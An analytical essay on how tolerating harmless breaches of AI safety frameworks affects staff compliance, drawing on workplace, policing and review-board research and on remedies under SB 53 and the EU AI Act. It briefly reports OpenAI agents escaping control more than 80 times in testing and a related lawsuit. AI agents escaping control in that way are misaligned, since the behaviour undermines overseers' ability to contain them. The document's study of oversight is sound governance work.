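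None of these influences explains much of how employees behave. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, cites an estimate from his earlier work with Blader that incentives account for about 10% of the variation. Perceived fairness may not explain any more. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, in which procedural justice had a correlation of −0.22 with harmful behaviour at work, or about 5% of the variation when squared. The correlation for fair outcomes, such as pay, was slightly stronger, at −0.28.

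Suppose a single harmless breach lowered employees' opinion of their company's fairness by half a standard deviation, which would be a lot for one incident, and suppose the whole correlation of −0.22 is causal. Their tendency to misbehave would then rise by 0.11 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.22). If that tendency follows a bell curve and 10% of employees were cutting corners before the breach, about 12% would do so afterwards. In a safety team of 50, this rough estimate amounts to one more person, though that person could be the one who runs the only test for a particular danger.

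The true effect could be larger, because surveys usually measure how closely managers follow fair procedures, not how much they violate them. In a field study, Colquitt and co-authors (2015) found that measuring both explained more of the outcomes they studied.

Tyler argues that fair procedures are the main source of employees' respect for the rules. But he assumes that a company's leaders want the rules followed, and he sets aside companies whose leaders break them for personal profit. He only remarks, with the Enron scandal in mind, that employees at such a company will probably notice and become less committed to its rules. That is close to the worry about harmless breaches, but the surveys did not test it, because they measured people's general opinion of their workplace, not how they reacted when a manager broke a rule.

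### Surveys of scientists

Scientists are more like AI safety staff than bankers are, because they do specialised work that few others can check. *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors* found that scientists who saw more unfairness in their institutions' procedures and rewards also admitted to more misbehaviour.

*The Importance of Organizational Justice in Ensuring Research Integrity* (Martinson, Crain and colleagues, 2010) reported a similar result from a questionnaire mailed to 5,000 randomly chosen academics at 50 leading American research universities. Respondents who felt unfairly treated reported more misconduct and less exemplary behaviour. The combination of unfair treatment and overcommitment to work was also associated with more misbehaviour, which may be relevant to AI companies with long working hours.

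Most of the breaches that scientists admit to are minor. Agres's *Ain't Misbehavin'?* describes a survey of more than 3,000 scientists with US government health funding, half of whom said they had failed to follow the rules of a grant in the past three years. Few admitted to inventing or falsifying data. These surveys therefore provide more evidence about skipped steps and poor records than about fraud.

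All of this evidence is self-reported, and the same scientists described both the unfairness and the misconduct. Scientists who have broken a rule may call their institution unfair as an excuse, and angry scientists may be more willing to admit misconduct. Admissions also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Estimates of the share of scientists who have used questionable research practices range from about 12% to about a third, but a survey that rewarded psychologists for telling the truth produced estimates of up to 100% for some practices.

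### What research on the police adds

Far more studies have looked at the police and the courts. In 2019, researchers combined 64 of them to examine each step of Tyler's theory. People who thought the authorities acted fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate were more likely to obey the law. The direct link between perceived fairness and compliance was weak. In studies that followed people over time, the researchers could not reliably find this direct link, but they still found the two links through legitimacy.

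This result weakens Tyler's theory less than it may seem to, because the theory says that fairness affects compliance through legitimacy. It also supports the claim that matters most here, that lower legitimacy leads to lower compliance. However, the studies' results varied widely, and following people over time does not rule out every other explanation.

A later analysis of 123 studies covering 200,966 people confirmed that people who see the police as fair also tend to see them as legitimate. Social identity seemed to explain part of this link, since people who thought the police were fair also identified more with the police or with the community the police represent. The analysis did not cover compliance.

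### Does unfairness come first?

These correlations do not show that unfair treatment makes people obey an authority less. As in the Dutch court survey, people may see an authority's conduct as fairer because they already respect it. Upbringing or neighbourhood may also affect both how people see the police and whether they obey the law.

In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) updated their 2017 essay, which challenged the common view that fair policing makes people obey the law and so reduces crime. They reached much the same conclusion. They accepted that newer studies gave some encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes and that fairer community policing improves people's opinions of the police, but they expected only modest effects on obedience. They thought fair treatment was worth having for its own sake.

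Nagin and Telep were especially doubtful that fair policing would prevent acts that are wrong in themselves, such as assault. Their doubts may apply less to safety procedures. Most people would refrain from assault even if they despised the police, but few people have a strong moral intuition about whether a company should test its models every three months or every six. People may follow a rule like that mainly because they respect whoever made it, so losing that respect could reduce compliance more.

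*The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) surveyed 617 people three times, most of them in high-crime parts of Baltimore, to test which came first, thinking the police were fair or feeling obliged to obey them. People who thought the police were fair in one survey were hardly any more likely to feel obliged to obey them in the next. There was some sign of the reverse, because people who felt more obliged to obey in the second survey rated the police as fairer in the third. The same could happen at an AI company if employees who already respect a safety board excuse its late test, while those who don't respect it take the delay as proof that they were right.

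The Baltimore result may partly reflect that few residents had a memorable encounter with the police between surveys, and so had little reason to change their views. An employee who learns that the board ignored a required review has a definite reason to change their view of the board.

Experiments can settle which came first, because the researchers decide who reads about unfair treatment. In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), 2,003 American adults each read one of twelve versions of a story about a traffic stop. The officer's treatment of the driver affected how legitimate participants thought the police were, but not their stated intentions to comply.

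Even the effect on legitimacy is open to doubt, because readers fill in details that a story leaves out. Someone who reads about a rude officer may picture a rougher neighbourhood or a more suspicious driver, and react to that. Researchers can check for this with placebo tests, in which they ask readers about things the officer's manners should not have changed. In this study, the placebo tests and people's explanations in their own words revealed several problems that weaken causal claims. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) also warns of limitations in such experiments.

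The warning applies to any experiment in which people read about a fictional AI company. Readers who learn that its board skipped a review may assume that the company is careless in other ways, and rate it lower because of that assumption. The researchers would need to ask readers what they had assumed.

### Trials of fairer treatment

The best reply to these criticisms comes from trials that changed how police officers behaved. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) tested intensive training in fair procedure in a randomised trial. According to *Police stops to reduce crime*, the trial took place in three cities and compared trained with untrained officers at crime hot spots. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made fewer arrests. Residents were less likely to see the police as harassing or violent, and crime fell.

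This is stronger evidence than a survey, because the researchers changed the treatment and then observed behaviour. It still doesn't show that crime fell because residents felt a greater duty to obey. Trained officers may have calmed more arguments, for instance, or spent their time differently.

*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review of 28 studies of police training and similar measures. People who dealt with the police under the fairer approach were more likely to report complying and cooperating, with an odds ratio of 1.62 across eight evaluations. If half of them would have reported doing so anyway, that would raise the share to about 62%. The odds ratio for legitimacy was similar, at 1.58 across seven evaluations, but was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.148).

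The experiments do not fit Tyler's theory neatly. Better treatment raised legitimacy but not compliance in the traffic-stop story, while in the training studies it raised compliance without a clear effect on legitimacy. People may cooperate with a polite officer because it is pleasant, without changing their view of the officer's right to give orders.

Cooperation can increase after trust falls. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* describes a study in St. Louis County, Missouri, in which extra patrols briefly reduced residents' trust in the police and their ratings of police fairness. In the long term, residents of those areas were more likely to cooperate with the police.

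### From police stops to safety boards

Most people deal with the police rarely and briefly, usually with an officer they don't know. Engineers and committee members deal with the same board for years. They know its rules and may know why a breach happened, so they can tell a harmless lapse from a cynical one better than a driver stopped by the police can. A single late test should affect them less than it would a stranger, but a pattern of breaches could affect them more because they would see all of it.

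The employee surveys are a better guide than the policing research, although their results rely largely on self-report. Tyler also cites a study by Kim and Mauborgne, in which managers of multinationals' subsidiaries were more willing to accept head office's strategic decisions if they thought the process was fair. Those managers had their own expertise and dealt with head office repeatedly, as research teams at an AI company have theirs and deal repeatedly with its safety board.

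Safety staff may also care about what the rules are for. An engineer who stops respecting the board may still test a model thoroughly because she fears what it could do. Distrust can even make people more careful, as when Murati checked what Altman had told her. Lost trust therefore seems more likely to reduce compliance with rules that staff consider pointless than with rules they would follow anyway.

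### Late reports, thin evidence and silence

If staff did comply less, they could do so in several ways, and a board would notice some much sooner than others.

| Form | Example at an AI company | Would the board notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Late submission | A team sends its test results a week after the deadline. | Yes, if it records dates |
| Thin evidence | A report says that a model passed but not how hard the testers tried. | Only if it asks for details or repeats the test |
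| Forum shopping | A manager takes a plan to whichever executive is likeliest to approve it. | Only if the executives compare notes |
| Silence | An engineer finds a flaw and does not report it. | Rarely |
| Resignation | A committee member leaves. | Yes, but perhaps not the reason |

The closest real examples come from institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects in the United States. Like an AI safety board, they depend on information from the people whose plans they judge. In *The IRB paradox* (2005), the psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher argued that researchers who feel that a board has treated them unfairly may deceive it, and that boards will rarely find out.

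*Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) describes an anonymous survey, to which roughly 400 to 600 researchers replied, and stories that some of them told. One researcher, frustrated by slow reviews, routinely began collecting data before the board had approved a study. Others filled their applications with boring detail and left out the controversial parts. The stories show what resentful researchers sometimes do, but not how often, because people with a grievance may have been the most eager to reply.

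*More Than Cheating* (Spellecy and May, 2012) discusses forum shopping, in which researchers submit a study to one board after another until one approves it. In one case, researchers withdrew a study that a board was about to reject, to avoid having to tell other boards about the rejection. An AI company usually has only one safety board, so a manager would instead look for a way around it, such as describing a new model as a minor update. The University of Pittsburgh similarly exempted Gerald Schatten's stem cell research from full review based on information he had supplied.

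Silence is harder to study because it leaves no record. *Organizational and Psychological Issues in the Commercialization of Research at Universities* (2024) explains that scientists who feel unfairly treated may bypass their university's technology transfer office, which handles patents and licences, and never tell it about an invention. At an AI company, employees might leave a failed test unreported. But employees who still trust the safety board may also keep quiet out of fear, for example because of the uncertainty that OpenAI's dismissed researchers described.

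Resignations after a breach can make a safety committee laxer even if no remaining member behaves differently, because the most careful members may be the ones who leave. Axon, for example, lost nine ethics board members who cared enough about its procedures to resign over them.

The comparison with review boards is limited because researchers mostly complained that the boards were slow, demanding or unclear, not that they excused too many breaches. Some of them might have liked a more lenient board. But Spellecy and May also describe boards that apply the same rules differently from one meeting to the next and never explain why. An AI safety board would invite that complaint if it excused a senior executive's missed deadline and then rejected an engineer's report for being late.

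### Other reasons people comply

Trust is only one reason staff follow the rules. A company facing penalties under California's SB 53 has reason to enforce its deadlines even if its staff no longer trust the board. Engineers may also submit complete evidence because they want the board to approve their model, or because a manager will ask about it at their next review.

Borry, Mohr and Tummers (2018), in *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following*, found that public employees follow written rules more when their organisation applies them consistently. Tolerating a breach could therefore weaken compliance even if no trust is lost, because people may be unsure whether the rule still applies.

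Research on scientists suggests that the working environment matters more for research integrity than individual characteristics do. Haven, Tijdink and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior*, surveyed academics in Amsterdam about how often they thought misbehaviour occurred. The research climate by itself explained about 22% of the variation in their answers, compared with 16% for pressure to publish and 7% for individual factors. Veselska, Sirucek and colleagues (2026), in *Favorable research environment is a key determinant of research integrity*, also stressed the environment after surveying ten countries in Central and Eastern Europe.

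Pressure to release a model could mislead anyone trying to measure how a breach affects later rule-following. A company in a hurry might skip a security review in March, and its engineers might send the board weak evidence in April. Even if staff trusted the company less by then, the hurry could explain both lapses, so the engineers might have sent equally weak evidence if the review had gone ahead.

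## Whether to record, disclose, reopen or void

A body that discovers a harmless breach has to decide separately whether its original decision stands and what to do about the breach. Keeping a sound release does not mean excusing the lapse behind it, though the two are easily confused. A company can keep a model on sale and still log the lapse, explain it in public or dismiss the person responsible. Bagley objected to the harm done by striking down good regulations, which is compatible with an agency admitting its mistakes.

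The table lists eight responses, roughly from the least to the most burdensome. "Fairness" stands for the view that people are owed a proper procedure, "results" for the view that a breach matters only if it could change the decision, and "precedent" for the view that tolerating one breach leads to others.

| Response | What it repairs | Main cost | View that most favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private log | The body can notice a pattern | A few minutes, and a record that a court could demand | All three |
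| Report to a superior body | Someone with more power can judge the breach | Senior people's time | Results, precedent |
| Public disclosure | Outsiders stop relying on a false belief | Reputation and legal exposure | Fairness |
| Amending the rule | Staff no longer face a rule they can't keep | A weaker promise | Results |
| Formal ratification | Nobody doubts that the decision stands | A meeting, and a temptation to approve things afterwards | Results |
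| Fresh decision | People who were left out get their say | Delay and repeated work | Fairness |
| Sanction | Others see that the rule still applies | Fear, which encourages hiding | Precedent |
| Voiding | Nobody keeps a benefit from the breach | A sound decision is lost | Fairness, in serious cases |

The order can change with the case. Dismissing a chief executive costs far more than asking a committee to vote again.

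### Logging a breach and passing it up

A log of breaches is worth keeping even for someone who cares only about results, because a reviewer who sees them one at a time can't tell that there have been 20. But the log does little for anyone outside the body, and it includes only the breaches that somebody reports.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers the first three responses. Anthropic promises to investigate any reported breach promptly, take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report is true, and document the findings. It will usually report a harmless breach only to the board, in a quarterly update. The policy mentions public disclosure only for breaches that involve a material safety risk, and even then the company can choose not to disclose.

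Staff can choose who receives a report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive it. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, noted that the detailed reporting policy was written for employees and board members but also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that test the models. Anonymous reports go through an outside company's software. The policy covers only breaches of the safety framework, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that AIWI said were not yet public.

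Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation when they make a report, and promises that no non-disparagement clause, in which an employee agrees not to criticise the company, will stop anyone from raising safety concerns. In March 2026 an update added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break the policy. The informal route may be the most useful addition for preventing breaches, because an engineer who hears that a model is exempt from review can ask whether this is true without accusing anyone.

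These are a company's promises about its own conduct, but Californian law now backs some of them. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, they may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law. Since a large developer breaks the law by not following its own framework, this should protect someone who reports a harmless breach of that framework. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. SB 53 doesn't cover most of a company's engineers, although other Californian whistleblower laws may protect them.

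The law also addresses a counterfactual similar to the one that harmless breaches raise. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

### Telling the public and changing the rule

Public disclosure chiefly helps people who relied on the rule, and it can be short. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described, and what this meant for the level of risk. The company can therefore report lapses there regularly instead of announcing each one. But the company decides which cases are noteworthy, and the requirement concerns safeguards, so a late meeting or a missing signature could easily go unmentioned.

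The 2024 disclosure shows how a company can respond to different lapses in different ways. Anthropic admitted to the late tests, the weak elicitation and the missing buffer, and also to replacing some placeholder tests of model autonomy without first amending its policy, as one reading of the policy required. It rewrote the ambiguous wording. It kept the standard for elicitation and began tracking the gaps. It also lengthened the testing interval, saying that this would avoid rushed work. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

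Tracking compliance is hard to object to. Loosening a rule after breaking it is more doubtful, because each time a company does so, staff may learn that missing a deadline is a way to get a longer one. To amend a rule fairly, the company should ask whether it would have wanted the change if nobody had broken the rule. A six-month interval might be justified on that basis, since the tests took longer than expected. Someone other than the team that missed the deadline should probably make that judgment.

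SB 53 limits quiet amendments. A large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not have to say in the justification that anyone had broken the old version, though the justification would be more informative if it did.

### Ratifying a decision or making it again

Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated, allows a company's board to ratify a defective corporate act, such as issuing shares without a required vote, under section 204 of its corporation law. The board passes a resolution that identifies the act and its date, states what was wrong with the authorisation and approves the ratification. If the original act needed a shareholder vote, the ratification generally needs one too. The company must notify shareholders, and anyone who wants to challenge the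 ratification normally has 120 days to go to court. If no challenge succeeds, the law treats the act as valid from the day it happened.

This procedure is attractive because the board must write down what went wrong before it can correct it, whereas a company that carries on regardless never has to record the error.

In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), a Delaware court held that ratification can repair a failure to get consent but cannot override a refusal. The company had sold shares even though the holder of most of its common stock had withdrawn his consent, and it later tried to ratify the sale. The same distinction would suit a safety board. The board can approve an action afterwards if staff forgot to ask, but if it refused and managers went ahead, a later vote under pressure should not count as approval.

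Section 204 applies to acts that could be void because of a defect in their authorisation. A model release that breaches an internal safety rule usually isn't such an act, so AI companies would have to copy the procedure into their own frameworks. They should also make it slightly unpleasant to use, for instance by publishing the number of ratifications each year, because people have no reason to seek approval in advance if the board will ratify anything later.

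A fresh decision goes further than ratification because the board considers the evidence as if it had not yet decided, instead of asking only whether to stand by what happened. On Crummey's view, a body should decide afresh when it left out someone entitled to take part. The board may still simply confirm a release that already has millions of users. This is less likely if the excluded members speak first and the board has real power to withdraw the model or add safeguards. If the board can only agree, it would be more honest to apologise without holding the meeting.

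### Penalties in California and Europe

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on "the severity of the violation". The Attorney General, who alone can sue, does not have to show that the breach changed anything. The law doesn't define severity, so a court could impose only a token penalty for a harmless breach, or treat a deliberate breach as severe whatever its result.

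The law separately forbids false or misleading statements about whether a company has followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that breaks a rule and then publishes a report saying it kept the rule may therefore break the law twice. This is sensible for harmless breaches, because a company can avoid the second violation simply by reporting the breach truthfully.

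The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for these companies. The law defines large developers as those with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue. Anthropic also says that its Responsible Scaling Policy may meet some of the legal requirements, but that separate compliance documents cover others. Like OpenAI, it could therefore break its best-known safety rules without necessarily breaking the framework that the law enforces.

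The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the EU's AI Act. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Missing an internal deadline is not an offence in itself, but it could be evidence that a provider neglected those duties. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to carry out the safety frameworks they adopt under it.

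California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. If a court accepts this kind of argument, a company's violations of its own procedures could be used as evidence that it misled the public, even if no law enforces those procedures directly.

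### When to undo the decision

Voiding a decision is rarely a good response to a harmless breach, and with AI models it may not be possible. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't recall them. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it, but this will hurt customers who built products on it.

American courts have had to choose a remedy when expert panels broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires panels that advise the government to meet in public and include a fair balance of views. In 1994 an appeals court upheld an order barring the Fish and Wildlife Service from using a scientific panel's report on the Alabama sturgeon. The judges thought the agency would have little reason to obey the Act if it could still use the report.

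In 2020 a federal judge in Washington chose a milder remedy for a presidential commission on policing that had drawn its members from law enforcement and had not followed the Act's rules on balance and openness. He allowed the government to publish the commission's report but required it to include a notice that the commission had broken the law. In January 2026 a judge in Massachusetts declared that the Energy Department had violated the Act when five researchers worked privately on a report about climate change. The department had already disbanded the group, so there were no more meetings to open to the public.

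The 2020 notice would suit AI companies well. Developers usually publish a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, with each major release. If a company released a model without its required board review, it could say so in one sentence on the first page with almost no effort, and readers could then decide how far to trust the rest. The company would find this embarrassing, which gives it a reason to hold the review.

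Voiding a decision makes more sense when the breach is planned, as when managers skip reviews because they expect any sound release to stand. The company may then have to withdraw a sound release to change that expectation, though it would do better to discipline the managers first.

### Outside reviewers

Most of these responses depend on someone finding the breach. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that an independent firm regularly check whether a company follows its own framework. They distinguish this from checking whether the framework is any good, so a company with weak rules could still get a perfect score.

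One proposal describes three levels of outside review for a company's safety commitments. In the cheapest version, one of the four biggest accounting firms reads organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the fullest version, accountants and AI experts also interview staff, observe work and examine technical systems every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary. The reviewer can turn a vague promise into specific checks. If a company promised to keep a safety case up to date, for example, the reviewer could check whether it had named two people to monitor the safety case and met after each release.

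Homewood and colleagues consider three responses when a reviewer finds a breach: leaving the schedule unchanged, delaying certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delaying them until it complies in all areas. Even the fullest version of their proposal requires compliance only in key areas. That seems right, since delaying every release until the company complied in all areas would give a late test the same consequence as a skipped review.

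Outside reviews are likely to improve compliance. In some research, employees performed better when they expected an audit, and staff sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from their managers. But staff may also censor themselves because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain financially from the release. Reviewers want to keep their clients, which gives them a reason to be lenient. And if a review shows that a company knew about a potential harm and did not act, someone could later use the review to prove negligence. A company's private log carries the same risk, so lawyers may advise against keeping a detailed one.

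A yearly review is also slow for this industry. If a company skipped a model's review in January, the yearly review could uncover this as late as November, when the model may already have two successors. It would still help with the pattern of breaches and give outsiders the independent count of breaches they need to tell an honest company from a secretive one.

These reviews remain mostly voluntary. A California State Assembly committee's version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of compliance from 2030, but the final law did not. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that a newer law, SB 813, creates state-approved auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the audit is relevant to the company's liability but does not settle it. Another law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register from 2029.

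California may go further. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations in November for mandatory independent testing and verification throughout a model's development, and for giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that under the existing law the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices but checks their claims, and that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

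### Rewarding honesty without selling permission

A company that expects punishment for every breach it admits will admit fewer. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It now faces a lawsuit that cites this admission and also accuses it of withholding details. The underlying attacks did real damage, so OpenAI could hardly expect forgiveness, but lawyers at other companies may still conclude that saying little is safer.

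Automatic forgiveness has the opposite problem. If admitting a breach costs nothing, a company can break a rule whenever it likes and then confess.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders discover 10% of the breaches a company hides, and that the company pays SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for each. Hiding a breach then costs the company $100,000 on average. The penalty for a breach it reports itself has to be below $100,000, or the company will save money by hiding the breach. That penalty also has to exceed the company's gain from the breach, or the company can profit by breaking the rule and then reporting it.

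| What the company gained by breaking the rule | Penalty that both deters the breach and encourages disclosure |
|---|---|
| Nothing (an accident) | Anything below $100,000, including zero |
| $30,000 of staff time | Between $30,000 and $100,000 |
| $5 million from launching a week early | None |

In the last case, the company would profit even if outsiders discovered every hidden breach and it always paid the maximum fine, so better detection would not help much without a larger fine. These calculations leave out damage to the company's reputation, which might matter more than the fine. But they do suggest treating accidents and deliberate breaches differently, because forgiving an accident does not permit deliberate breaches.

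Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots. Pilots and others send NASA confidential reports of their own mistakes and of hazards they notice, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who sent them, except when a report concerns a crime or an accident.

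A pilot who reports a violation can also avoid a fine or suspension if the regulator learns of it some other way. For this to apply, the violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days, and the regulator must not have found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. Even then, the regulator waives only the penalty and can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

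The system has received more than two million reports, so these limits evidently have not deterred everyone from reporting. The total can't show how many mistakes pilots still hide or how much safer the reports have made flying.

An AI version could use similar conditions, but confidentiality would be difficult. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies build leading models, so a report about a late test on one would identify the company. It would be easier to protect individual engineers than to keep their employers anonymous. A company could also promise that staff who quickly report their own accidental breaches will not lose pay or promotion over them.

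### Two breaches in one release

Suppose a company's rules require a safety test every three months and a board review before each release. The test finishes three days late. An executive then falsely tells staff that the legal department has exempted the model from the board's review, and the staff believe it and release the model. When the truth comes out, outside experts examine the model and the missing papers and find that the company would have released it with the same safeguards anyway.

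| | Late test | Review skipped on a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Explain it to those who relied on the deadline | Tell the board, apologise, and let it consider the release afresh |
| Results | Log it, and change the deadline if it serves no purpose | Punish the false claim, check other exemptions, and ratify the release |
| Precedent | Log it, and object where staff can see | Punish the executive openly, and watch for further breaches |

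All three views support keeping the model in use. They also support treating the false claim much more seriously than the late test, but for different reasons. On the fairness view, the executive took away the board members' chance to be heard. For someone who cares about results, the concern is that the next model to skip its review might be dangerous. For someone worried about precedent, it is that staff have just seen how easily a senior person can get round the board.

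They disagree more about what the board should do next. If outside experts have already checked everything, someone who cares only about results would see little value in a full rehearing and would settle for a short resolution stating what went wrong. Crummey would probably think the board members deserve more. They also disagree about whether to publicize the late test. An outsider who relied on the three-month interval has some claim to an explanation, but a company might reasonably worry that announcing every small lapse will make lapses seem normal.

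When the false claim comes to light, nobody yet knows whether the release was sound, though the example assumes everyone does. At that point, someone who cares only about results also has a strong reason to want the missing review done quickly, because it may show that the model needs another safeguard. The company might restrict the model until the board has met. The views lead to different conclusions only once the review is finished and the result is reassuring.

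If both rules were in the framework that SB 53 enforces, the company would have broken the law twice, but the penalty for the late test should be far smaller than for the other breach. The company may also have published a statement that it had followed its framework. The employees who wrote the statement acted in good faith because they believed the executive, but a court would have to decide whether the company can rely on their good faith when its own executive had misled them.
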